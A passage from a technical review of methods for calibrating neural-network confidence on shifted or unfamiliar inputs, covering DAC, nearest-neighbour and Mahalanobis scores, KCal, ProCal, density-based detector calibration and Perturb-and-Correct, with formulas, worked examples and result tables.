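In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed using the neighbour distance to detect inputs from new classes. They measured it only at the penultimate layer and flagged an input as new if its distance exceeded a threshold. DAC uses the same distance measure and values of k, but at several layers.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 was essential in tests by Sun and colleagues. In-domain inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than new-class inputs, so two in-domain vectors can be far apart because both are long. Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together in feature space, and set the threshold to accept 95% of in-domain images. With scaling, the share of new-class images that were also accepted fell by 61 percentage points.

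DAC is usually applied to ordinarily trained networks, where the distance is a weaker signal than after contrastive training. For an ordinary ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 84.4% for the distance over four sets of new-class images, compared with 86.2% for the energy score, which uses only logits. The distance did much better on textures (97.4% against 86.0%) and worse on the other three sets. With contrastive training, its average rose to 90.9%. In an ordinary network, the penultimate-layer distance therefore beats the logits on only some kinds of input, so it is more promising as an addition to them than as a replacement.

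Using the k-th neighbour rather than the nearest one makes the distance less sensitive to a single odd training image. A suitable k depends on how many vectors are stored. In Sun and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the best k was 1,000 with all the training images and 10 with a random 1% of them. The two versions performed almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 90.9% and 90.6% after contrastive training. Tomani and colleagues therefore store 1% of the training images for ImageNet, about 12,800, and set k to 10. For the CIFAR datasets they store all the training images and set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

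The "density" in DAC's name refers to how closely training examples are packed around an input. If k of n stored vectors lie within a distance r of it, then the smaller r is, the higher the density. For feature vectors with m numbers, scaled to length 1, the estimate in Sun and colleagues' analysis is

$$\hat p=\frac{k}{c\,n\,r^{\,m-1}}$$

where c is a constant that depends on m. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it. With 512 features, increasing r by just 1% lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 160. DAC does not compute this density. It uses r itself, which grows as the density falls but over a much narrower range, so that S(x) changes gradually from one input to the next.

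### Fitting the weights

An optimiser chooses w_0 and the layer weights to minimise the squared error between the corrected probabilities and the true labels of the validation set, which is the Brier score up to a constant factor. Because the validation images are all in-domain, DAC can learn the effect of distance only from differences among them. If the network makes more mistakes on validation images further from the training data, the fit gives distance a positive weight. DAC then extends this trend to inputs further away than any validation image.

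Suppose a network has two classes and one layer, and every validation image has the logits 2 and 0. Half the images have a neighbour distance of 0.3, and the network is right on 80% of them. The other half have a distance of 0.6, and it is right on 70%. The squared error is lowest when confidence matches these percentages, which requires temperatures of 1.44 and 2.36. The straight line through these two pairs of distance and temperature has w_0 = 0.52 and w_1 = 3.06. For a blurred picture with the same logits at a distance of 0.9, the line gives a temperature of about 3.3 and a confidence of 0.65. A single temperature would give all of these images, including the blurred one, a confidence of 0.75.

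DAC's confidence of 0.65 for the blurred picture would still be 15 percentage points too high if the network classified only half of such pictures correctly. Tomani and colleagues saw a sign of this risk when they tried validation sets ranging from a tenth of the full size upwards. More validation data improved calibration on clean images but worsened it on the most heavily corrupted ones, which they attribute to overfitting to in-domain data. In the overall average, though, all three corrections they tested did better with DAC than without it at every size.

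DAC does not allow negative layer weights, because they would give the most unfamiliar inputs the highest confidence. Suppose one layer has a weight of −2 and w_0 is 2. For the logits 4, 2 and 0, a distance of 0.3 gives a temperature of 1.4 and a confidence of 0.77, while a distance of 0.7 gives a temperature of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.96. At a distance of 1.2, the temperature is −0.4. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order of the logits, so the class with the lowest logit becomes the prediction. An unconstrained fit could still produce negative weights, because a typical validation set contains few distant inputs and errors on them would barely affect the total. As long as w_0 is positive, non-negative weights prevent both the rise in confidence with distance and the reversal of the logits.

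Engineers can then apply a standard correction to the rescaled logits. Temperature scaling adds little at this stage, because dividing by S(x) and then by T is the same as multiplying all of DAC's weights by T. Tomani and colleagues also tried four more flexible corrections:

- Ensemble temperature scaling (ETS) mixes three sets of probabilities: those at a fitted temperature, the uncorrected ones, and equal probabilities for all classes.
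- IRM, a form of isotonic regression, fits a function that rises in steps and keeps the predicted class.
- DIA trains a small neural network to change the logits without changing their order.
- SPL fits a smooth curve to the confidence of the predicted class.

The two stages can also be fitted together. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) does this for 3D object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as classify them. It replaces the neighbour distance with a density estimate from a normalizing flow, a type of neural network. It then fits the temperature and the effect of density on it jointly by minimising the NLL.

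### Results on corrupted images

The main experiment covers 12 combinations of network and dataset. Tomani and colleagues trained three networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and used six already trained networks for ImageNet. Three of these six, BiT-M, ResNeXt-WSL and ViT-B, were first trained on much larger image datasets. The table gives the ECE in percent for temperature scaling (TS) and ETS, averaged over clean images and all 18 types of corruption at five severities.

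| Data and network | No correction | TS | TS with DAC | ETS | ETS with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.49 | 4.96 | 4.39 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 19.05 | 6.25 | 5.66 | 6.30 | 5.66 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 19.26 | 5.21 | 4.59 | 5.21 | 4.59 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 16.44 | 11.37 | 10.66 | 10.56 | 8.96 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 | 11.54 | 6.48 |
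| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 23.83 | 8.80 | 8.77 | 8.76 | 8.40 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 10.50 | 4.47 | 3.48 | 4.01 | 3.34 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 13.28 | 6.59 | 4.81 | 6.34 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.49 | 8.81 | 8.79 | 8.40 | 7.99 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.71 | 7.17 | 4.40 | 6.56 | 3.98 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-WSL | 15.44 | 8.03 | 7.32 | 8.03 | 5.63 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.34 |

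DAC lowered the mean ECE in 59 of 60 comparisons across the five corrections, but by very different amounts. It cut the mean ECE by 44% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling, and by 39% for DenseNet-169 with ETS. With temperature scaling, it made almost no difference for Xception (8.81 to 8.79) or for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 (8.80 to 8.77). The Brier score was unchanged to four decimal places in both cases. One would expect this if DAC had learned nearly the same temperature for every image, which would make it effectively the same as ordinary temperature scaling.

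The only failure was with DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, where adding DAC to DIA raised the ECE from 11.02 to 15.01 and also worsened the Brier score and the NLL. Tomani and colleagues do not explain this result, but they ran DIA without tuning its settings, which may have contributed.

For ViT-B, applying no correction is a strong alternative. Temperature scaling raised its ECE from 3.78 to 4.23, and Hekler and colleagues later found a similar effect in newer networks under heavy corruption. Adding DAC lowered the ECE to 3.80, close to the uncorrected value. Combining ETS with DAC gave an ECE of 3.34, only 0.44 percentage points better than no correction.

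DAC helps mainly on damaged images. For six of the 12 combinations, Tomani and colleagues also list the change in ECE on clean images and at severity 5. DAC lowered the ECE at severity 5 in all 30 comparisons. On clean images, ECE rose in seven comparisons and fell or stayed about the same in the rest. The largest increase was 0.47 percentage points, for BiT-M with temperature scaling, where ECE at severity 5 fell by 6.40 points. This is a better trade-off than fitting the temperature on noisy validation images, which gave little or no benefit on clean ImageNet pictures.

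Giving each input its own temperature does not fully explain these gains. Parameterized temperature scaling (PTS) also does this, using a small neural network that receives only the ten highest class scores, but it had a lower mean ECE than ordinary temperature scaling in only four of the 12 combinations. Temperature scaling with DAC beat PTS in 11 of them. For DenseNet-169, the ECE was 7.93 with PTS, 6.59 with ordinary temperature scaling and 4.81 with temperature scaling and DAC. The hidden-layer distances therefore seem to add information that PTS did not extract from the logits, though a better method might still extract it. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) reports that its logit-only method matches or sometimes beats corrections that use DAC.

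### Brier score and log-likelihood

ECE alone is weak evidence, and the two proper scores give conflicting results for DAC. SPL does not produce the full set of probabilities needed to compute these scores, which leaves 48 comparisons. DAC lowered the Brier score in 44 of them, left it unchanged in three and raised it in one. For every combination, a method with DAC had the lowest Brier score. Most of the differences are small. For DenseNet-169 with ETS, the score fell from 0.6507 to 0.6443, about 1%, while the ECE fell by 39%. Much of the Brier score reflects the network's wrong answers, which DAC cannot change. DAC's weights are also chosen to minimise the Brier score, although on clean images.

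DAC lowered the NLL in 35 of the 48 comparisons and raised it in 13. Nine of the 13 increases were among the 12 networks calibrated with IRM. For ResNet-152, for example, the NLL was 2.465 with IRM alone and 2.561 with IRM and DAC. With ETS, DAC lowered the NLL for all 12 networks.

However, a method without DAC had the lowest NLL in eight of the 12 combinations, including all six on ImageNet. For five of the ImageNet networks this was IRM, and for ViT-B it was the uncorrected network, by a margin of only 0.0001. Tomani and colleagues describe the NLL as similar with and without DAC, which is fair for ETS but not for IRM. The NLL and Brier score can disagree because under heavy corruption the correct class is often far down the ranking, and a small change in its low probability can change the NLL a lot while barely affecting the Brier score. There is good reason to use DAC when only the confidence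 of the predicted class is needed, but the NLL is worth checking first if the probabilities of all classes will be used.

All these results concern synthetic corruption, and Roschewitz and colleagues call for tests of such methods on real-world shifts.

### New-class inputs

To test DAC on new classes, Tomani and colleagues mixed ImageNet test pictures with ObjectNet pictures from the 200 classes that ImageNet lacks, and measured how well confidence separated the two groups. DAC raised the AUROC in all 30 comparisons (six networks with five corrections each). The table shows the results with temperature scaling, in percent.

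| Network | Without DAC | With DAC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 84.75 | 85.27 |
| DenseNet-169 | 84.92 | 85.50 |
| Xception | 77.83 | 77.91 |
| BiT-M | 78.47 | 82.79 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | 82.30 | 82.83 |
| ViT-B | 83.77 | 84.24 |

Only BiT-M gained more than one percentage point. With IRM, the gains were larger for some networks, such as 2.19 points for DenseNet-169, partly because IRM started with a lower AUROC.

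Two features of the test make the results harder to interpret. BiT-M, ResNeXt-WSL and ViT-B were pretrained on large datasets before ImageNet, and that data may have included some of the "new" classes. ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, so a large distance might reflect an odd viewpoint rather than an unknown object. DAC does not reject inputs itself, so an application that has to reject unknown objects still needs a threshold on the corrected confidence.

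### Time and memory

For DenseNet-169 on ImageNet, Tomani and colleagues timed several corrections on one graphics card (an NVIDIA Titan X).

| Correction | Total fitting time | Time per image in use |
|---|---|---|
| SPL | 131 s | 34.0 ms |
| ETS | 149 s | 34.1 ms |
| DAC | 826 s | 37.1 ms |
| DIA | 11,090 s | 38.2 ms |

DAC took about 14 minutes to fit: 176 seconds to extract features from the sampled training images, 453 to process the validation set and search for neighbours, and 197 to optimise the weights. At inference, it took about 3 milliseconds, or 9%, longer per image than ETS.

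The neighbour search stays fast partly because the set of stored features is small. For a ResNet-152 with features from the early layers, all four groups and the logits, DAC stores about 4,900 numbers per training image. At four bytes per number, 1% of ImageNet takes up roughly 250 megabytes, while the full training set would need about 25 gigabytes. These features must be available wherever the network runs, whereas temperature scaling needs only one number.

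The slowdown can be much larger in other settings. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) applied DAC to every layer of DeBERTaV3, a transformer trained to classify text. Processing one test set took 785 seconds with DAC and 8.4 seconds with temperature scaling. The paper's own method, which searches for neighbours at just one layer, took 9.1 seconds. Repeating that search at a dozen or so layers should add less than ten seconds, so much of the slowdown probably comes from the paper's implementation of DAC.

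### A test on text, and the labels of the neighbours

The same experiments are an independent test of DAC's calibration. Hashimoto and colleagues trained one classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDb) and also tested it on restaurant reviews (Yelp). They trained another on MNLI, a collection of texts from many genres, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shifted texts for this task came from a separate collection, SNLI.

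They compared DAC with their own method, kNN-UE, which also uses the neighbours' labels. DAC treats an input as familiar if training examples lie nearby, even if most of them are not in the predicted class. kNN-UE multiplies the logits by a number that is larger when the neighbours are closer and when more of them are in the predicted class. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over five training runs.

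| Test set | No correction | Temperature scaling | DAC | kNN-UE without labels | kNN-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (in-domain) | 4.42 | 4.10 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| Yelp (shifted) | 4.69 | 5.10 | 2.35 | 2.23 | 1.45 |
| MNLI (in-domain) | 8.36 | 2.73 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| SNLI (shifted) | 9.77 | 3.92 | 2.27 | 2.12 | 1.80 |

DAC had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all four sets. Its ECE was also lower on the task of recognising names of people, organisations and places when the text changed from broadcast news to newspaper articles (7.91 against 12.76) or telephone conversations (14.42 against 19.69). These domain shifts occur naturally rather than through artificial corruption of the data.

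The comparison may overstate DAC's advantage, though. On IMDb, temperature scaling hardly improved even the in-domain ECE, which is unusual. Label smoothing, a simple change to the training targets, reached an ECE of 1.88 without a neighbour search. DAC also did not improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. On Yelp, its AUROC was 97.86%, against 98.20% for temperature scaling, a difference well within the variation between runs.

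The version of kNN-UE without labels used only the final layer and had a slightly lower ECE than DAC on every set in the table, so using distances at many layers brought no advantage over using one on these tasks. Hashimoto and colleagues suspect that the weights are hard to optimise with so many layers.

Adding labels helped on three of the four sets. On Yelp it reduced the average confidence of wrong predictions from 0.82 to 0.72, while the average for correct predictions fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. An input can thus lie close to the training data and still warrant lower confidence, for instance if it is near the boundary between two classes. DAC has to rely on the logits to identify such cases.

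### Limits of the correction

Dividing the logits by a positive number cannot correct a wrong answer. In the first example, DAC lowers the confidence from 0.87 to 0.58, but if the blurred picture actually shows the second class, the prediction is still wrong. The confidence also cannot fall below 1/K for K classes, or 0.5 for two, because the most probable class always has at least an equal share of the probability. If a new scanner causes a two-class network to be wrong on 70% of certain images, a well-calibrated confidence for these would be 0.3, which no temperature can produce.

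Distance can also rise for harmless reasons. If a change of lighting moves a picture from distances of 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.9, but the network is still right 75% of the time on such pictures, DAC's confidence of 0.58 is too low. DAC can distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones only to the extent that they affect different layers and the validation data led to suitable weights for those layers.

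There is also a mathematical limit to how far DAC can lower confidence. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\,u\cdot v\le 4$$

so their distance never exceeds 2. With non-negative layer weights, it follows that

$$w_0\le S(x)\le w_0+2\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l$$

With the weights from the first example, the temperature cannot exceed 0.5 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6.5. At this temperature, the logits 4, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.44, not far above the minimum of one third. But if the logits are ten times larger, the confidence is 0.95 even at the greatest possible distance.

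In practice the limit is often lower. Many residual networks apply a ReLU at the end of each block, so the activations there are never negative. The angle between two such feature vectors is at most 90°, so their distance is at most √2, or about 1.41. If both layers in the example end in a ReLU, the temperature cannot exceed 4.74, and the confidence for logits of 4, 2 and 0 cannot fall below 0.48.

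The bound matters most for the inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem, whose logits grow without limit. In the earlier example, the larger of two logits leads by 0.1α when the input is scaled by α. With a temperature of 6.5, confidence reaches 0.993 at α = 325 instead of α = 50, but it still approaches 1 as α grows. Pixel values are limited, so this mainly affects other kinds of input, such as sensor readings with no fixed maximum.

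Without the scaling to length 1, the distances could grow along with the logits. If the temperature were 0.5 + 0.05α, for example, the lead after division would approach 0.1/0.05 = 2, and the confidence would level off at 0.88 instead of approaching 1. But raw distances separated familiar from unfamiliar images very poorly in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so removing the scaling could make DAC worse on realistic inputs.

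Other solutions change the classifier itself. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data. Such a network computes the logit of class k directly from distances to the training examples x₁, …, x_N:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{ki}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$$

where the numbers a_ki are learned and γ is positive. Far from every training example all the terms shrink to zero, so the logits become equal. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps an ordinary neural network but adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. In a ReLU network with this addition, the extra class provably dominates the original ones as an input moves far enough from the training data.

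## Other ways to measure how unfamiliar an input's features are

DAC measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distances to its neighbours. Other methods use the distance to the average of each class, an estimate of density, or the disagreement between altered copies of the network. Some only produce a score for flagging unusual inputs, while others correct the network's confidence.

### Distance to the class means

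Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) combined distances from several layers before DAC did, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to detect new-class inputs and images altered to fool the network. At each layer l, they average the training feature vectors of each class c to get a class mean μ. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far, and in which directions, feature vectors spread around their class means. For an input with feature vector h(x), the Mahalanobis score is

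$$M_l(x)=\max_c\;-\bigl(h_l(x)-\mu_{l,c}\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma_l^{-1}\bigl(h_l(x)-\mu_{l,c}\bigr)$$

The score is zero when the input lies exactly at a class mean, and it falls as the input moves away from the nearest class mean. The inverse covariance gives distance more weight in directions where training features vary little. Suppose the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. An input 2 units from the nearest mean scores −1 if it is offset in the first direction and −16 if it is offset in the second.

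The final score is a weighted sum of the scores at all layers. Logistic regression fits the weights using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whereas DAC needs no unfamiliar examples. The final score is not a probability, so it needs a further step before it can replace the network's confidence.

Using a single covariance matrix means assuming that the features of every class spread in the same way. This makes the matrix feasible to estimate. For a ResNet-50, a separate matrix for each ImageNet class would have about 2.1 million distinct entries. It would also have no inverse, because each class has at most 1,300 images and there are 2,048 features. But the scores can be misleading when classes spread differently. Suppose there is one feature, and two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The shared variance is then 5. An input 4 units from the first class's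 mean is very unusual for that class, but it gets the same score, −3.2, as an input 4 units from the second class's mean, which is ordinary for that class.

A version that uses only one layer is still a strong detector. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, applied it to the last hidden layer of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, where it separated ImageNet pictures from similar-looking new classes with an AUROC of 78.8%. Using only the 96 directions of lowest variance raised the AUROC to 81.8%, while using only the 96 of highest variance lowered it to 68.3%. The new classes therefore differed from familiar images mostly in directions where familiar images vary little.

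### Kernel estimates on reduced features

KCal, which Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022), in *Taking a Step Back with KCal*, introduced, replaces the network's last layer. A small extra network first reduces the penultimate feature vector to at most 32 numbers, or 128 for ImageNet. KCal then compares the reduced vector g(x) with those of stored examples from the validation set, also called the calibration set. Each stored example gets a weight that shrinks with distance. The probability of class k is the share of the total weight that belongs to examples of that class:

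$$p_k(x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\varphi_i}{\sum_i\varphi_i},\qquad \varphi_i=e^{-\lVert g(x)-g(x_i)\rVert^2/2b^2}$$

The bandwidth b controls how quickly the weight falls. The extra network learns from the original training set, and the calibration set determines b. Both steps minimise the NLL.

Suppose b is 1 and there are three stored examples on a line: a cat at distance 1 from the input, a dog at 1.5 and another cat at 2. Their weights are 0.61, 0.32 and 0.14, so the probability of "cat" is 0.70. If the input moves 10 units further away along the line, all the weights become tiny, but the probability of "cat" rises to 0.996 because the nearest example's weight is now much larger than the others. With this kernel, KCal's confidence can therefore rise as an input moves away from the data, as it does in a ReLU network.

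Lin and colleagues prove that KCal's probabilities approach the true class frequencies, given the reduced features, as the calibration set grows. The proof assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it does not cover domain shift. Convergence can also be slow. With 32 reduced features, the bound on the squared error of the density estimate shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/9), where m is the number of calibration examples in a class, so halving the bound takes 512 times as many examples.

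They describe KCal as more robust to shift than other methods. Of their main tests, the closest to a test of shift uses two sets of medical recordings: brain recordings with six kinds of pattern, including seizures (IIIC), and sleep recordings with five sleep stages (ISRUC). In one version, calibration and test recordings may come from the same patients, and in the other no patient appears in both sets. The table gives, in percent, the ordinary ECE and the class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all classes rather than only the predicted one.

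| Data | Measure | No correction | Temperature scaling | KCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIC, shared patients | ECE | 9.28 | 4.45 | 2.62 |
| IIIC, shared patients | Class-wise ECE | 7.96 | 8.96 | 2.03 |
| IIIC, separate patients | ECE | 9.32 | 5.00 | 4.34 |
| IIIC, separate patients | Class-wise ECE | 8.07 | 8.97 | 4.68 |
| ISRUC, shared patients | ECE | 3.46 | 3.82 | 1.36 |
| ISRUC, shared patients | Class-wise ECE | 4.49 | 5.17 | 1.90 |
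| ISRUC, separate patients | ECE | 3.59 | 2.73 | 2.78 |
| ISRUC, separate patients | Class-wise ECE | 4.48 | 4.69 | 3.82 |

KCal had a lower class-wise ECE than temperature scaling in all four cases. With separate patients, however, it had only a small advantage in ordinary ECE on IIIC and no advantage on ISRUC. KCal is therefore most promising for a hospital that can calibrate a network with labelled data from its own patients, as Lin and colleagues suggest. Unlike temperature scaling, KCal can change the predicted class. It raised accuracy from 58.7% to 61.7% on IIIC with separate patients, but lowered it from 80.4% to 79.6% on ImageNet.

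### Correcting confidence by proximity

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the network's predictions and correct only their confidence. They define the proximity of an input from its average distance to its K nearest neighbours in the validation set, measured at the penultimate layer:

$$D(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert\Bigr)$$

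They use K = 10. Proximity is close to 1 in densely populated regions and close to 0 in sparse ones.

One study tested whether confidence already accounts for proximity by comparing inputs with similar confidence but different proximity in 504 ImageNet networks. In over 80% of the networks, accuracy differed significantly between the two groups, and the networks were typically more overconfident on low-proximity inputs. Temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the difference. This supports DAC's assumption, at least in-domain, that feature distances carry information about errors that confidence lacks.

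ECE can miss this problem because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a network gives every input a confidence of 0.7, but is right on 50% of low-proximity inputs and on 90% of equally common high-proximity ones, its ECE is zero. Xiong and colleagues therefore group predictions by proximity as well as by confidence before comparing confidence with accuracy. Their measure, the proximity-informed ECE (PIECE), is 0.2 in this example.

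Their method, ProCal, has two versions. One estimates how common each combination of confidence p and proximity D is among correct predictions (f₊) and among wrong ones (f₋). If r is the number of wrong predictions per correct one, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{correct}\mid p,D)=\frac{f_+(p,D)}{f_+(p,D)+r\,f_-(p,D)}$$

For a network with 80% accuracy, r is 0.25. If a combination is three times as common among wrong predictions as among correct ones, the corrected confidence is 1/(1 + 0.75) = 0.57.

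The other version sorts validation predictions into bins by both confidence and proximity, then shifts the confidences in each bin by half the gap between the bin's accuracy and its average confidence. In a bin with an accuracy of 0.65 and an average confidence of 0.85, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.80. Shifting by only half the gap limits the damage when a bin contains few examples.

Either version can lower the confidence below 1/K for K classes, which temperature scaling cannot do. However, ProCal corrects only the confidence of the predicted class and doesn't specify how to distribute the remaining probability among the other classes.

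Xiong and colleagues tested ProCal under shift with a large vision transformer. They fitted ProCal on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to ImageNet-Sketch, which contains 50,000 drawings of the same classes. Values are in percent.

| Initial correction | ECE | ECE with ProCal | PIECE | PIECE with ProCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.91 | 1.96 | 6.33 | 2.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.60 | 2.38 | 7.95 | 3.27 |
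| ETS | 3.16 | 2.07 | 4.92 | 2.97 |
| PTS | 1.62 | 1.60 | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| PTS with nearest neighbours | 3.14 | 1.15 | 5.71 | 2.58 |
| Multi-isotonic regression | 0.28 | 1.22 | 4.24 | 2.73 |

Temperature scaling nearly doubled the ECE, and ProCal then brought it below its original value. Multi-isotonic regression without ProCal, which uses only the network's outputs, had the lowest ECE. But its PIECE was 4.24, so errors at different proximities were cancelling out in the ECE. Which method is better here depends on whether confidence has to be right only on average or also for unusual inputs.

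Xiong and colleagues found a similar result on text when they calibrated a classifier on some genres of MultiNLI and tested it on others. ProCal alone lowered the ECE from 2.47% to 1.45%, and applying it after temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 1.70% to 1.22%. But adding ProCal to multi-isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.71% to 1.03%.

### The density of a detector's object queries

The two 3D detectors in *Query2Uncertainty* (May 2026) locate cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle. One, PETR, receives images from six cameras. The other receives points measured by LiDAR, a laser scanner, and uses an encoder called SECOND.

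Both detectors use 900 object queries, each a vector of 256 numbers. A transformer decoder updates the queries layer by layer until each represents one possible object. Separate output layers then turn each query into class scores, a 3D box and an estimate of the box's uncertainty. Because each object has its own feature vector, one strange object need not affect the confidence of every other detection in the scene.

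The method estimates the density of a query z after the last decoder layer with normalizing flows. A flow is an invertible neural network g that maps the features to a simple distribution, here a Gaussian with density n. The density of the original query follows from

$$\log q(z)=\log n\bigl(g(z)\bigr)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|$$

The last term accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses space around z. One flow per class learns from training queries that matched a real object. The method averages the flows' densities, weighting each class by its frequency, and rescales the log-density to lie between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the calibration set's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The result, δ, is negative for queries that are less familiar than usual. It sets the temperature for each query:

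$$T(z)=T\,\bigl[1+\gamma\tanh(s\,\delta)\bigr]$$

An optimiser chooses T and the sensitivity s, which must be negative for the temperature to rise as density falls. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so with the chosen γ of 0.2 the temperature can differ from T by at most 20%. If T is 1.5, s is −1 and a query's δ is −2, the query's temperature is 1.79. A detector usually converts each class score separately with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so for a logit of 2, raising the temperature from 1.5 to 1.79 lowers the confidence from 0.79 to 0.75.

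Density adjusts two other corrections as well. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. The density-aware version multiplies each of these by its own factor of the form 1 + γ tanh(sδ). For isotonic regression, the method first combines the confidence p with δ:

$$u=w_s\,p+w_d\,\delta+b$$

It then fits the step function to u instead of p. This version has no 20% limit. All three fits use only in-domain data.

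The experiments use nuScenes, a collection of urban driving scenes. They measure a detection version of ECE, which compares confidence with precision, the share of detections that match a real object. The table gives this error in percent, with a separate correction for each class. The camera and LiDAR columns are averages over corruptions such as snow, fog and motion blur at three severities. For the last two columns, the camera detector was trained on scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore.

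| Correction | Cameras | Cameras with density | LiDAR | LiDAR with density | Singapore | Singapore with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.04 | – | 22.49 | – | 10.11 | – |
| Temperature | 10.27 | 9.66 | 13.36 | 13.02 | 8.51 | 7.99 |
| Platt | 7.99 | 7.77 | 7.04 | 6.78 | 6.34 | 5.79 |
| Isotonic | 7.45 | 7.21 | 7.08 | 6.90 | 5.14 | 3.65 |

Density lowered the average error in every comparison, but only by 3% to 6% under corruption. Replacing temperature scaling with ordinary Platt scaling helped far more. Raising the 20% limit to 40% changed the error with temperature scaling only from 9.66 to 9.72 for cameras and from 13.02 to 12.75 for LiDAR, so the limit does not explain the small gains. The most encouraging result came from the natural shift from Boston to Singapore, where density cut the error with isotonic regression by 29%.

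Density also failed to reduce the error in some conditions, which the averages don't show. With Platt scaling on camera images, it reduced the error only in darkness, from 8.89 to 6.97, and slightly increased it in snow, fog, motion blur and excess brightness. With temperature scaling, it raised the error on clean camera images from 5.31 to 5.77. The benefit was more consistent on a second measure, which also scores how precise the locations are. On camera images, density improved this measure for all three corrections under every corruption.

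The same idea corrects the uncertainty of the bounding boxes. If a detector's variances are right, an interval meant to contain the true position 90% of the time will do so. The miscalibration area measures the average gap between intended and actual coverage at all levels. For LiDAR positions under corruption, density scaling lowered this area from 5.26% to 4.04%, but when the corruption was a spatial misalignment, it raised the area from 7.63% to 8.95%.

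A mixture of Gaussians, a simpler density model closely related to the Mahalanobis model, did almost as well as the flows. Its best camera error was 7.43, compared with 7.21 for the flows, and the computation took 0.58 milliseconds for a batch of 300, compared with 8.99. The experiments did not include DAC, so it is unclear from them whether density works better than neighbour distances.

### Disagreement between perturbed copies

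Perturb-and-Correct (May 2026) measures neither distance nor density. Quint makes many copies of a trained network, each with random changes to the weights of a hidden layer. In each copy, the next layer is then refitted so that its outputs on training images stay close to the original ones. If h(x) is the original activation, h̃(x) the perturbed one, and W₀ and b₀ the next layer's original weights, the new weights minimise

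$$\sum_{x}\bigl\lVert W\tilde h(x)+b-(W_0h(x)+b_0)\bigr\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert b-b_0\rVert^2$$

The refit needs no labels. The penalty λ keeps the new weights near the old ones. For classifiers, the prediction is the average of the copies' probabilities, and the entropy of this average indicates how unfamiliar the input is.

A small network shows why the copies can disagree under shift. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading in the training data. In the original network, one hidden unit passes on the first reading and the next layer doubles it. One copy adds half the second reading to the hidden unit, and another subtracts half. Without the penalty, refitting changes the next layer's weight from 2 to 1.33 in the first copy and to 4 in the second. The copies then give the same output when the sensors match, but can disagree when shift makes the readings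 differ.

| Readings | Original | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 and 0 (second sensor broken) | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 100 and 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The copies disagree when the relation between the sensors breaks. They agree as long as it holds, even if the sensors read 100 and no training example came close to that. Quint's theory also describes this limit. It attributes disagreement to the part of a perturbation's effect that cannot be predicted from its effects on the training examples.

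Quint compared Perturb-and-Correct with the Mahalanobis score for detecting new classes. The table gives the AUROC in percent for new classes similar to the familiar ones and for new classes very different from them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 87.98 | 93.25 | 78.82 | 92.55 |
| Perturb-and-Correct | 91.55 | 95.09 | 76.49 | 87.89 |

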